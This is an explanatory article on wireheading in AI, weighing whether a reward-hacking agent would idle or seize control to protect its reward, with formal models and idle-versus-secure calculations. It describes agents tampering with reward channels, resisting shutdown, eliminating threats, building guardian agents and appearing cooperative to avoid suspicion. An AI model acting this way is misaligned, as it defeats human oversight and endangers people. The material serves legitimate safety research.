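# Would a wireheading AI sit idle or seize resources to protect its reward?

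## What wireheading is and what the dispute is about

Wireheading means getting reward by controlling the channel that delivers it, instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The term applies to rats and people as well as machines. In artificial intelligence, it is mostly a worry about reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns how to act from a numerical reward that rises when it does well. A system that understood where the reward comes from might find that controlling its source is the surest way to get a high reward.

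Researchers disagree about whether an AI would wirehead, and disagree more sharply about what it would do afterward. Some think it would stop acting because it would have achieved its goal. Others think it would gather resources and get rid of anything that could cut off its reward, including people.

### The rats and the word

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure. Whenever the rat entered one corner, he pressed a button that sent current through the electrode. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds recalled that the rat left the corner and came back, left again and came back sooner, and stayed there after the third pulse.

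In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains with electric current by pressing a lever. Each rat had three hours in which the lever delivered current, then half an hour in which it did not, according to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an account of the paper on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West. When the current went to some sites in the brain, the rats kept pressing for as long as the experimenters let them. At other sites they did all they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference.

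*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that, with no current, a rat hit the pedal by accident about 25 times in its first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that. With an electrode in the right place, the rate could reach 7,000 an hour. Whether rats got enough depended on where the electrode was. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. But rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down when they had the pedal around the clock. One of them pressed about 1,000 times when given the pedal for an hour a day, and only 1,000 times in a full day with it.

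The starvation is the best-known part of the story. Olds gave rats 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just enough to stay healthy, and then offered them brain stimulation in the same box. They nearly stopped eating. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, some of the rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst, but in Olds's own account the experimenter intervened before that happened.

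Both sides of the later dispute could cite this behavior. The rats worked hard for stimulation, crossing a grid that shocked their feet and pressing one pedal up to 100 times to get access to another that delivered the current. But they also neglected to eat, whereas a rat that planned to maximize its stimulation over a lifetime would have stopped for food.

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction and is usually credited to Larry Niven. His 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* describes people with a wire to the brain's pleasure centre, who tend to die because they neglect everything else. AI researchers borrowed the word for machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) moves directly from Olds and Milner's rats to artificial agents, arguing that reward signals define a mammal's motives much as a utility function defines an agent's.

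### Reinforcement learning

An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an *observation* and a *reward*. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits a move such as "Knight F3" and gets back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won.

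An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In current systems, the policy is often a large neural network. An *episode* is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one game, whose total reward is used to train or guide the agent.

The usual objective is a discounted sum of rewards. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the agent is to make the expected value of this sum as large as it can:

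$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for more than a third of its full value. If no single reward can exceed 1, the sum of discounted rewards can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This bound is also roughly the agent's *horizon*, which is how far into the future it counts reward when it chooses an action. Some definitions instead use a hard cut-off, such as the end of the episode, and *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* uses a general "horizon function" that can give each future step any weight. An agent with a short horizon is *myopic*.

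The agent's horizon matters a great deal because it determines how much future reward the agent would lose by being switched off, even if its current reward is already at the maximum. Suppose two agents both receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and someone is going to switch them off after step 50. The agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ would lose about half a percent of its possible total discounted reward, while the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would lose about 60 percent.

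Saying that such an agent "maximizes reward" is ambiguous. In the theory, the agent predicts which actions will bring reward and picks the best. In practice, a training algorithm adjusts a network so that actions that earned reward become more likely. The formula doesn't determine whether the trained network predicts reward or cares about it in any sense. The term *reward maximizer* refers to the first kind of agent, which chooses actions for the future reward it expects from them.

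### A robot that likes blue

A *utility maximizer* also predicts and chooses, but it scores states of the world using its own function. It picks the action that should lead to the highest-scoring state.

Suppose one robot wants there to be blue things in the world, while another wants blue pixels in its camera. In an ordinary room, both would look for blue blocks and pile them in front of the lens. They could act differently if they found a roll of blue film, because only the second robot would get what it wants by covering its lens.

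Suppose the pixel robot's reward is the share of its camera image that is blue. A good pile of blocks raises this to 0.3, and blue film over the lens raises it to 1. The robot will use the film, and its designers' intentions give it no reason not to. For the other robot, covering the lens adds no blue things to the world, since the film already existed, and it keeps the robot from seeing where the blocks are.

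Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference down for an agent that acts once. Let $P(s \mid a)$ be the probability the agent gives to ending up in state $s$ if it takes action $a$, and $P(r \mid s)$ the probability it gives to seeing reward $r$ in that state. Each agent chooses the action with the highest score, and the scores are

$$\text{reward maximizer:}\ \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \Big[ \sum_{r} r\,P(r \mid s) \Big] \qquad \text{utility maximizer:}\ \sum_{s} u(s)\,P(s \mid a)$$

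The reward $r$ does not occur in the second formula. The first formula gives a high score to a state with film over the lens because the agent is nearly certain to see a reward of 1 there, however few blue things $s$ contains. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that offers pleasant delusions and leaves its user useless to the real world. Unlike a utility maximizer, a reward maximizer would get in. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard describes himself as having the utility maximizer's attitude. He does not take up methamphetamine because he values his health and his wife now and foresees that the drug would make him stop valuing them.

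This is a reason to build a utility maximizer, but someone has to write down $u$. That is fairly easy if the goal is to reach a won position in chess. It is hard, as Everitt and Hutter say, for a goal such as making humans happy, and harder still if the agent represents the world in a form its designers can't read. The term "utility function" can also mislead, because an agent whose utility function takes the camera image as its input is the same as the pixel robot.

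It is also hard to tell the two apart by watching. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an older thought experiment, describes a machine that sweeps a camera around and fires a laser wherever the picture has enough blue in it. Any observer would conclude that it destroys blue objects, though its program uses only pixel values.

### Two acts with one name

People call two different acts wireheading. In one, such as putting film over the lens, the agent takes over its reward channel, the physical route by which reward reaches it, and its goal stays the same. The channel could be a sensor, a wire, a memory cell or a person typing scores at a keyboard. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized agents, includes a toy grid where an agent that steps on a special tile can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number the program can safely hold, about $10^{16}$.

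The other act is rewriting one's own code. The chess agent described by Everitt and colleagues discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, so every position, even a lost one, counts as perfect.

Everitt and his co-authors kept the word "wireheading" for the first act and called the second a kind of self-modification, but usage has never settled. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) notes that people also use the word for tampering with the program that computes the reward, which typically runs on a computer near the agent. The paper treats feeding that program false information as a different problem. Whether the program is part of the agent or part of its surroundings depends partly on how one defines the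 agent.

The narrower usage is better because the two acts raise different problems. An agent that rewrites its goal must judge the change by some standard. If it uses its current goal, the chess agent can see that its later self would stop trying to win, so it has a reason to leave the code alone. An agent that seizes an outside channel doesn't face this difficulty, because it still wants high reward afterwards and still uses whatever planning ability it had to pursue it.

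Wireheading is related to *reward hacking*, a broader term for exploiting any flaw in how a reward is set up. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the special case in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, illustrates the distinction with small agents in a grid world. The agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and they earned extra reward for relieving simulated needs. Each pick-up of the key relieved a need, so an agent could keep dropping it and picking it up again, which Metoyer calls farming. He calls it wireheading when an agent presses a button that resets the needs directly.

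His agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Abandoning the task did not maximize reward on the layouts he checked, where the best trajectories pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal. The trained agents' choices stayed close to random. That looks like a failure to learn, which suggests that a trained system can end up pressing such a button without being a reward maximizer in the sense above.

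### Three questions

People who argue about wireheading are often answering different questions, and an answer to one does not commit them to an answer to the others. For example, someone can consistently think that an ideal reward maximizer would fight to keep its reward and that no laboratory is building one.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have an incentive to take control of its reward, because no observation could refute the idea that the reward itself was the goal. Others argue that it depends on the agent's design, and that a utility maximizer, for example, would not interfere with the reward channel.

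The dispute is about what an AI would do after it wireheads. On the *self-limiting view*, best known from the half-joking "Lebowski theorem", it would wirehead with little effort and then do nothing further of consequence. The opposing view is *reward seizure*, in which the AI would take control of its reward channel and then remove whatever could interrupt the reward. A third view is that either can happen, depending on the agent's time horizon and on what threatens the reward. Everitt and colleagues described both possibilities in 2016. Their self-deluded agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards, or it might not care whether anyone shut it down, and they left the exact conditions open.

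People disagree about whether the systems developers now train resemble such an agent. Some think reward shapes a policy during training without becoming the policy's goal. Proponents of shard theory, who expect training to produce many situation-dependent drives rather than a single goal, argue along these lines. Others think some trained models do come to aim at reward, but only within the current episode. Still others hold that today's systems are not yet the worrying kind of agent, but that developers could build long-horizon planners that would be, and that the law should stop developers from doing so.

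## The agent that sets its reward to the maximum and stops

The self-limiting view rests on the idea that an AI would find it easier to change its reward than to take over the world. A takeover would require outwitting governments, acquiring factories and defeating the people who fought back. An AI able to do all that could surely also overwrite a number in its own memory. If it cares only about that number, overwriting it is quicker and less likely to fail, and once the number is as high as it can go, there seems to be nothing left to do.

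### The Lebowski theorem

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at Harvard, made the argument in a tweet, writing that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the contented layabout in the film *The Big Lebowski*. It is more a joke than a theorem, since it has no proof and does not define "harder". The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents it as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. On Bach's view, such an AI would foresee how long this would take and hack its reward function instead. Handelman (2018) shared the tweet on a security blog in April 2018, in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*.

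The idea appeared before the tweet, in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. The narrator reads a history of computing that includes a law of least resistance for machines, under which a dim machine does what it is told, while a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. One result is the "mimicretin", a computer that pretends to be stupid so that people will leave it alone.

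In *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum poster who claims no expertise and has read neither Bach nor Lem makes the same argument, asking why a superintelligent agent wouldn't just add to its reward number in a loop. The poster argues that this would be the fastest and surest way to raise the number, and that even a crude search for ways to get reward would find it. The poster concludes that advanced AIs would most often fail by "bricking" themselves, meaning they would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else. Developers could safeguard the number, but the safeguards would get weaker as the agent got smarter.

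The argument applies beyond paperclips. Suppose an AI's reward is the number of smiles that its cameras detect. It could raise the count by covering the solar system with microscopic smiley faces, but it could also feed the cameras a stored picture, add to the counter directly or bribe a programmer to do it. Each of these alternatives seems to take less ability than rebuilding the solar system, so an AI that could do the rebuilding should also be able to do them. The argument is hard to dispute for an agent that aims at its reward, but it doesn't apply to a utility maximizer whose goal is the smiles themselves. People usually have this second kind of agent in mind when they talk about paperclip maximizers.

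A ceiling on reward also supports the argument that the agent would stop. An agent that already gets the highest possible reward can't increase it at that step, whatever it does. Some people imagine the agent writing infinity into its reward register, so that no further action could add anything. This creates a problem before the agent acts, because any plan with some chance of infinite reward has infinite expected reward, and the agent can't rank a careful plan above a reckless one. A real computer would store a very large finite number instead, and how long that number stayed there would still matter.

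The words "bother" and "harder" in Bach's sentence wrongly suggest an agent that minds effort. A reward maximizer adds up expected rewards, and effort is not part of that sum. It ranks a hard plan below an easy one only if the hard plan brings reward later or is more likely to fail. People often set themselves goals that are much harder to reach than a large supply of drugs.

Bach also compares hacking the reward with doing a harder task instead. An agent that fears interruption doesn't face that choice, because it can hack its reward first and protect it afterward. The ease of hacking explains why an agent would do it, but is very weak evidence about whether the agent would go on to protect its reward.

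### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

A more careful version of the self-limiting view dates from 2019 and concerns AI systems that are still in training. Developers will produce many less capable systems on the way to training a superintelligence. At some point a system becomes able to tamper with its reward. If tampering is easier than getting smarter, the system will tamper, and from then on it has nothing to gain from greater intelligence. A hackable reward would then limit the danger, because development would stall before the system could do much harm.

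The argument depends only on easy tampering becoming possible before dangerous ability, not on how a superintelligence would behave once it had its reward. Much safety research tries to make rewards harder to tamper with. If the argument is right, and researchers close off the easy routes without solving the rest of the alignment problem, developers would lose this safeguard and could end up with a system that is both very capable and misaligned. Moderate progress on safety might then be more dangerous than very little, although this is the most speculative step in the argument.

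Developers' repairs would make wireheading a less reliable safeguard. An AI that sits at maximum reward and ignores its work has no commercial value, so its developers would find the route it had used, close it and train another system, even if every safety researcher refused to help. Each repair would rule out the agents that easy tampering can satisfy, delaying wireheading until agents were more dangerous. After enough repairs, the first agent to reach its reward channel would have to beat strong defences, and by then the main obstacle in its way might be the people who maintain them.

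A similar problem arises when wireheading is used to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy old enough to have produced many. The explanation works only if all members of advanced civilizations retreat into artificial bliss. If even a few declined, they would keep expanding, and we would expect to see them.

Developers could also deliberately give the AI a harmless action that earns more reward than anything else it could do. The action would be nearly impossible below some level of ability and easy above it. One half-serious suggestion is to reward the AI for carving an insult into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. A system with advanced nanotechnology could do this easily and would then have no reason to do anything worse.

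Such a trap has two problems. If the reward is too attractive, a weak AI will spend all its time on hopeless attempts to get it. And if the reward lasts only as long as the letters do, a strong AI with a long horizon has a reason to get rid of anyone who might erase them. Rewarding only the combined act of carving the letters and then shutting down would address the second problem. The first would remain, because the AI still has to do useful work while a much larger reward is available.

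### Guarding the signal

The robot that wants blue pixels in its camera image has put blue film over its lens, and it now expects the maximum reward for as long as the film stays on. But someone might peel the film off or switch the robot off. If the robot counts future reward, it will prefer plans that make this less likely, and covering the lens hasn't damaged its ability to plan. It might start by locking the door. A much more capable agent might conclude that it would be fully safe only if no other agents existed except those that served it. The incentive to protect the reward is clear, though how many resources this would take is a separate question. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* proves a version of this incentive for an idealized agent that acts as if it only wanted to survive.

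If the robot didn't bother to protect itself, its builders could easily switch it off. They would then try another design, which would probably be unsafe too if they were still that far from a safe one. So the safety valve gives little lasting protection, whether or not the robot protects itself. Lem's mimicretin already protects itself by pretending to be useless, because it has learned what its owners do with machines that seem useless.

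A cleverer answer is that if wireheading is so easy, the agent could also rewrite the part of its program that predicts the future, so that it forecasts a 100 percent chance of keeping its reward forever. That would take far less work than taking over the world, and afterwards the agent would see no threats to deal with.

An agent deciding whether to rewrite its predictions can only use the ones it has now. The robot predicts that covering its lens will raise its reward to 1. It also predicts that if it rewrites its predictions, people will be just as likely to remove the film as before, and it will no longer be on guard because it will think it is safe. So it expects more reward from covering the lens, and the same or less from the rewrite. In the same way, someone afraid of burglars can tell the difference between buying a lock and taking a pill that makes them believe they have one.

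An agent can therefore tamper with its reward and leave its expectations alone without inconsistency. This doesn't take a special design, because an agent that evaluates every option with its current expectations, as planners ordinarily do, will reject the option of rewriting them.

Some agents could still break themselves by accident. A robot that doesn't represent itself as part of the world might learn from experience that its reward is high whenever a certain place in a program contains a large number. It might then edit the program to keep the number large, not realizing that the program is its own. The edit would destroy the function it uses to compare its options, so every action would get the same high score, including actions that let people switch it off.

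This could produce the harmless AI that the self-limiting view describes, but only if the robot is capable enough to find and edit the program and also fails to recognize the program as itself. Even then, it might not sit still. When all actions score the same, the robot's choice depends on how the code breaks ties, and it might repeat its last movement until someone cuts the power.

An AI with a very short time horizon could also destroy itself in another way. Suppose training has left it with the goal of making current flow through the wire that used to carry its reward. Over the long run, it would do best by collecting energy and feeding it through the wire slowly. But if it cared only about the next moment, it might send as much current through itself as it could and burn out.

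### A second agent to keep watch

Even an AI that wrecks itself may leave something dangerous behind. Suppose the AI with the wire can write programs on an outside computer, and understands how to build AI systems, before it gains access to its own code. It could write a second agent whose goal is to keep current flowing in the first one's wire. If the first AI later burned out, the second could retrieve the ruined circuit boards from the trash and put all the resources it could get into powering and protecting them.

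The first AI has a clear reason to want a capable guardian. If it hacks its reward and then does nothing, its operators will probably switch it off within days. With a guardian, it could stay at maximum reward for billions of years.

Whether the AI would accept its own destruction depends on what it values. If it wants the reward signal to continue even after it stops working, it can accept being destroyed as long as the guardian, a second machine that protects the signal, survives. If it values only the reward it receives as a working agent, it would still want the guardian but would also take care to stay intact. In both cases, people watching the AI would see it go quiet, much as Bach predicts, while the guardian did the harm.

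### Whether laziness would last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are well known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that giving an AI a real dislike of effort would work. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives their reasons. A very lazy person who sees a good chance to create a hard-working servant to do all their work from then on has a reason to do it because they are lazy. Someone who doesn't especially dislike work, but stops once a job is done, might still find creating the servant about as easy as doing the job.

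Yudkowsky and Soares also separate being lazy from being easily satisfied. They report asking people who claimed to have no large ambitions whether, if they had a friendly genie that reliably granted their wishes, they would consider wiping out malaria if the two of them made the case for it. Someone may leave the world as it is only because changing it takes too much effort, and a smarter agent with more resources gets more done for the same effort. They add that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is unsatisfied overall. So a wireheading AI at maximum reward has a reason to stop only if it wants nothing besides reward.

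Developers could try to train laziness into a system by penalizing it whenever it did more than a problem required. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would change the system only superficially, and that the change would fail by the time the system was capable enough to cure cancer and had begun to reflect on and modify itself. In their view, it is simpler for a mind to push the world in some direction than to push a little, stop, and avoid building anything that pushes harder. They also think companies wouldn't try, because a lazy AI makes less money than a tenacious one.

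The argument about the servant is more convincing, since it requires only that delegation take little effort. The claim that training would fail is a forecast based on what they call a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and they offer no experiment that tests it. But the servant argument also has a gap, because a lazy AI would need a servant that did what it wanted, and its own developers had just failed to build an AI that did what they wanted. An AI that understood this might decide that a powerful servant was a bigger risk to its reward than the people it already had to deal with.

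The idea of a harmless wirehead probably appeals partly because people who are high all the time tend to become worse at organizing anything. A contributor to a discussion of *Reward button alignment*, a forum post about AIs that want someone to press their reward button, notes that an AI has no mechanism by default that would impair it in this way. For contrast, the contributor mentions a Scott Alexander novel in which permanent peyote users run Mexico and are extremely organized and dangerous because of the drug. Developers could add such a mechanism by giving an AI less computing power as its accumulated reward rises. But the AI would need that computing power to protect its reward, so a long-horizon agent might treat the people who control the computing power as another threat.

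### When idling pays

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. An agent has already hacked its reward and receives 1 in every period while its channel survives. Let $s$ be the chance that the channel survives from one period to the next, and $\gamma$ the agent's discount factor. The first reward is certain, the second arrives with chance $s$, and so on, so the expected discounted reward is

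$$V = 1 + \gamma s + (\gamma s)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma s}$$

If the agent idles, $s = 0.99$, so there is a 1 percent chance each period that someone cuts it off for good. It can instead try to secure the channel. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and success raises $s$ to 0.9999. If it fails, people shut the agent down at once and it gets nothing.

For a patient agent with $\gamma = 0.999$, idling is worth $1/(1 - 0.999 \times 0.99)$, or about 91. A secured channel is worth about 909, and a 0.8 chance of that is worth about 727. The agent should try to secure the channel even though it has a one in five chance of losing everything. An impatient agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ gets about 9.2 from idling and 8.0 from the attempt, so it should idle.

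The attempt pays if its chance of success is above

$$p^* = \frac{1-\gamma s_{\text{idle}}}{1-\gamma s_{\text{secured}}}\Bigg|^{-1} = \frac{1-\gamma s_{\text{secured}}}{1-\gamma s_{\text{idle}}}$$

which is the value of idling divided by the value of a secured channel. For the patient agent the threshold is about 0.10, and for the impatient one about 0.92.

| Case | Idling | Trying to secure the channel | Chance of success needed |
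|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.999$ | 91 | 727 | 0.10 |
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 9.2 | 8.0 | 0.92 |
| One episode of 10 periods, no discounting | 9.6 | 8.0 | 0.96 |
| $\gamma = 0.999$, channel already safe | 909 | 792 | 0.92 |

With these numbers, the agent idles if its discount factor is below about 0.962, a horizon of roughly 26 periods, and acts to protect its reward if the factor is higher. An agent that counts reward without discounting until the end of an episode idles if the episode is shorter than 48 periods. A short enough horizon therefore makes an agent idle, but the threshold depends on how often people interrupt the reward.

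In the last row, the agent is as patient as the one in the first, but its channel already has a 0.9999 chance of surviving each period, and securing it would raise this only to 0.99999. The agent would be risking a lot for a small gain, so it idles. This suggests that developers could make an AI less dangerous by giving it good reason to expect that its reward will continue. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, because a refusal needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Its leading candidate is some forms of reward-seeking. The offer would hold only while nobody caught the AI behaving dangerously, and only if it didn't make the AI less useful or risk giving it more ambitious goals.

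*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes a related proposal. Developers would influence which motives for reward hacking are prominent in a model before reinforcement learning begins, so that any hacking strengthens a motive they have chosen. Under both proposals, developers actively manage the AI's motives, whereas the old safety valve relies on the AI putting itself out of action.

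An agent that openly idles is much more likely to be switched off than the table assumes, because its developers want to replace it. If they have an even chance of switching it off in each period, then $s = 0.5$, and idling is worth only about 1.8 to the impatient agent and 2.0 over the episode of 10 periods. Trying to secure the channel is still worth about 8.0 in both cases. The uselessness that makes an idle AI sound safe can therefore give even a short-sighted agent a reason to act. The agent need not do anything violent, since it could keep doing its job well enough to avoid suspicion while it collected the hacked reward.

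Poor odds can also keep a patient agent idle. If the attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, it is worth about 45 to the agent with $\gamma = 0.999$, half the value of idling. But this agent is waiting for a better chance, and might act as soon as it became more capable or its operators became careless. With the original odds, a dislike of effort would keep the patient agent idle only if it disliked the work of securing its channel as much as losing about 636 units of reward, when it receives 1 unit per period.

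These figures all assume that the agent can still plan. *Wireheading as containment* describes an AI that finds its own internal simulations more rewarding than the outside world and collapses all its future reward into the present, so that the future no longer gives it a reason to act. The post acknowledges that this would need a kind of hardware that doesn't exist. The calculation suggests that the patient agent would also have a reason not to alter its expectations this way. If it rewrote them so that $s$ seemed to be 1, its formula would give 1,000. By its present expectations, though, the real $s$ would stay at 0.99 and the rewrite would be worth at most 91, compared with 727 for trying to secure the channel. Only an agent that mistook the output of its own formula for the reward would choose the rewrite.

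## The universal reward maximizer that acts as if it only wanted to survive

Researchers have formalized the claim that a wireheading agent would protect its reward, using variants of AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. No real computer could run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough that they can derive what it would do.

### AIXI

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) compares AIXI to a chess computer with enough computing power to play perfectly by working through every combination of moves. AIXI likewise works through every course of action it could take. Because it doesn't know the rules of its world, it does this for every set of rules that a computer program could express.

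Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that AIXI would get in return. AIXI throws out the programs that contradict what it has seen so far, and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program 25 bits long therefore counts for 1/32 as much as one 20 bits long. Let $\ell(q)$ be the length of program $q$, and $R_q(\pi)$ the total future reward that $q$ would give an agent with policy $\pi$. AIXI follows the policy that makes this sum, taken over the remaining programs, as large as possible:

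$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} R_q(\pi)$$

No computer can evaluate the sum, partly because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will stop producing output. Cruder versions work on small problems, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention one that plays Pac-Man. They add that some experts doubt this route leads to human-level AI. But AIXI values only reward, which makes it a reward maximizer in the strictest sense.

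### A box that rewrites the agent's inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau give an AIXI-like agent a device they call the delusion box. Everything the agent receives from the world passes through the box, and the agent chooses the program that the box runs. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged.

Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. The agent can have the box replace every reward with 1, and it will do so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. Using the box is certainly better when

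$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.6 by doing its job will therefore switch to the box by the time it is about 71 percent sure the box exists. One that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91 percent sure.

Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. The box falsifies only the reward, so the agent can see if someone is coming to switch it off.

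### Keeping the code intact

An agent that can't be harmed loses nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau therefore put the agent's program inside the environment, where the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. A separate, infinitely fast computer runs whatever program is there at each step.

They define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, the reward maximizer's best behavior is exactly the same as the survival agent's.

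The reward maximizer's original program sets the box to output 1. If something replaces the program, the replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reward is therefore 1 while the original program is intact and 0 otherwise, which is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also look the same number of steps ahead, so the same actions are best for both.

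This argument requires that the program can only be the original or the simpleton. It also requires that the agent can see what is really happening while it fakes its reward, and that it already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect that an agent that has to learn about its environment will eventually behave the same way, but they don't prove this. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

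The agent resists the change largely because its replacement would be a simpleton. If the replacement were instead a program that only kept the box's output at 1, the reward would continue and the original agent would have no reason to resist. A reward maximizer protects its program only to the extent that its reward depends on the program. In practice, people who shut down a wireheading AI would be unlikely to leave its reward at the maximum, so a real shutdown is more like replacement by the simpleton.

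Wanting to survive doesn't determine how much harm the agent would do to others. It might just become timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. After enough of these deletions, the agent never tries action 0 again, so it wouldn't find out if the action later became harmless. They mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways an agent could reach a safe state. An agent that hides could look much like the idle one in the self-limiting view. But Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe Daniel Dewey's work on AIXI-like agents that get their rewards from human users. Such an agent would try to replace the users with a mechanism that gave rewards more reliably.

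Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximizer with three other designs. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes and an agent that tries to predict its observations would both use the box, but they would have to replace their observations to do so, and could then no longer see danger. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because it can't learn about the world from data it has written itself. It would still guard its program to keep learning.

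### A world without threats

The wireheading agent in *AIXIjs*, the software demonstration with the sensor-altering tile, behaves differently. It starts by searching a grid for a reward dispenser. It plans only six steps ahead, so the tile doesn't affect its behavior until it is within six steps. The agent then gives up the search and goes straight to the tile. After that, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent "loses interest in doing anything useful".

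This is what the self-limiting view predicts, but it happens because nothing in the grid can switch the agent off or undo the change to its sensors, so all its actions are equally good. If the grid contained a trap that ended the rewards, the same agent would have a reason to avoid it, at least when the trap was within six steps. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which even a patient agent idled when its channel was already safe.

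Another experiment in *AIXIjs* shows that an agent can sit still out of caution. The agent starts in a corner and assigns a high probability to traps in the adjacent squares. It expects to lose 5 points per step forever if it falls into a trap, and only 1 point per step if it waits. There are no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole run and never finds out. It would move if waiting began to look worse than the traps, although someone watching might think it was as harmless as an agent at maximum reward.

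### What death is worth

The survival result relies on the simpleton's reward of 0 being the lowest possible. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how much this assumption matters. It defines death as the point when the agent stops receiving observations and rewards, and so can no longer act. The steps after death add nothing to the agent's total reward, so death is worth the same as a reward of 0 forever.

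Whether that is good or bad depends on the range of rewards. Suppose an agent expects an average reward in the middle of its range for ten more steps:

- With rewards from 0 to 1, living is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 and dying is worth 0, so the agent avoids death.
- With rewards from −1 to 0, living is worth 10 × (−0.5) = −5 and dying is worth 0, so the agent seeks death.

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every option by the same amount. Here it reverses the choice because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain, immediate death.

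The risk of death can also make an agent turn down a larger reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that can choose between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 2 with an even chance that everything ends before the agent receives it. The expected reward for the next step is 1 either way. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe reward is worth 1 and always gambling is worth 2/3. The difference comes entirely from later rewards that the agent might not live to receive, so an agent that cared only about the next step would be indifferent.

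Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the range of rewards as a safety measure. If all of an AI's rewards were negative, it would have an incentive to destroy itself as soon as it was capable enough, rather than improve itself to the point where it threatened people. Developers wouldn't have to write a rule saying which abilities are too dangerous, so the AI would have no such rule to get around. They acknowledge that a suicidal AI would be a safety risk in itself, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

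Wireheading creates another problem for this proposal. If 0 is the highest possible reward, an AI that controls its reward channel can get 0 at every step, the same value the proposal assigns to death. It then has no reason to destroy itself or to resist being switched off. That indifference might be good enough, but it depends on the channel being unable to carry a positive number. The tile in *AIXIjs*, for example, sets the reward far above anything available in normal play. An AI that could do the same would expect an enormous reward for every step it stayed alive, whatever range its designers intended.

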